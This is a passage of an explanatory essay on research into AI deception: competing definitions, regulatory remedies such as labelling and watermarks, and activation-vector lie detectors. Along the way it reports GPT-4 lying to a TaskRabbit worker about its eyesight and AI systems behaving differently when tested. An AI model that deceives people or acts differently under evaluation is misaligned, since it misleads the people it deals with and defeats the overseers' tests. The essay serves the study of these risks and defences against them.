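The reply is a good defence of studying the risk but a weaker defence of the word, because the definition is so broad. It covers a language model that repeats a common myth, such as that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, because training rewards the model for imitating text and not for being right. The authors admit that such cases are more debatable than a strategic lie. Chen and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, use a narrower description, in which a system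 induces false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits itself. GPT-4's story about its eyesight would fit that description, but the knuckle myth probably would not, since it is hard to see what the model gains. Chen and colleagues also consider the risk better established than before, with evidence from language models and from agents that carry out tasks.

### The proposed remedies

Park and colleagues want regulators to treat any AI system capable of deception as at least "high risk", the second-highest of the four levels in the European Union's AI Act. Developers would have to assess the risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and delay release until reliable tests showed the system was trustworthy. But some of the systems they describe behaved differently when tested, so the tests would have to be better than the ones in their examples.

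They also call for "bot-or-not" laws, which would require companies to tell customers when they are talking to an AI and to mark AI-generated pictures and videos, for instance with a thick red border. Because a border could be removed, they suggest adding watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that are hard to erase. The study of interpersonal closeness gives this proposal some support, because if AI is better than humans at winning trust only when people think it is human, a label should remove much of its advantage. But a label would not have stopped GPT-4 from lying to the TaskRabbit worker unless the law also covered what a model writes when it contacts strangers on its own.

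The most technical remedy is an AI lie detector, which relies on the kind of vectors that Hinton was describing in 2015. Researchers look for a pattern of numbers inside a language model that goes with true statements. They can then check whether the model is treating a sentence as false while presenting it as true. They can also change the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting the pattern. If the model's internal vector is (3, 4, 0) and the pattern for honesty is (0, 0, 2), adding gives (3, 4, 2) and subtracting gives (3, 4, −2). In one experiment, a model with the pattern added named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain even when the user asked for a lie. With the pattern subtracted, it placed the highest mountain in the United States, though the user had only asked for a fact. Researchers are still exploring this approach. In November 2026 Quanta Magazine listed a story about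 work that inserts "thoughts" into language models to find out whether the models can report them.

A lie detector of this kind can catch only some of what Park and colleagues call deception. They distinguish a truthful model, whose statements are true, from an honest one, whose statements match its internal picture of the world. A model that has absorbed the knuckle myth and repeats it is honest but wrong, so the detector would not flag it. Park and colleagues also warn that making a model more truthful could backfire, because a more accurate picture of the world, including what people believe, can help it deceive.

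The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board has since listed the survey among the resources for a brief on AI deception, which the United Nations University has summarised. The board recommends more truthful training methods and limits on what AI systems can do on their own, but warns that the systems may adapt. It also wants countries to agree on testing standards before more advanced forms of deception become part of widely used products.
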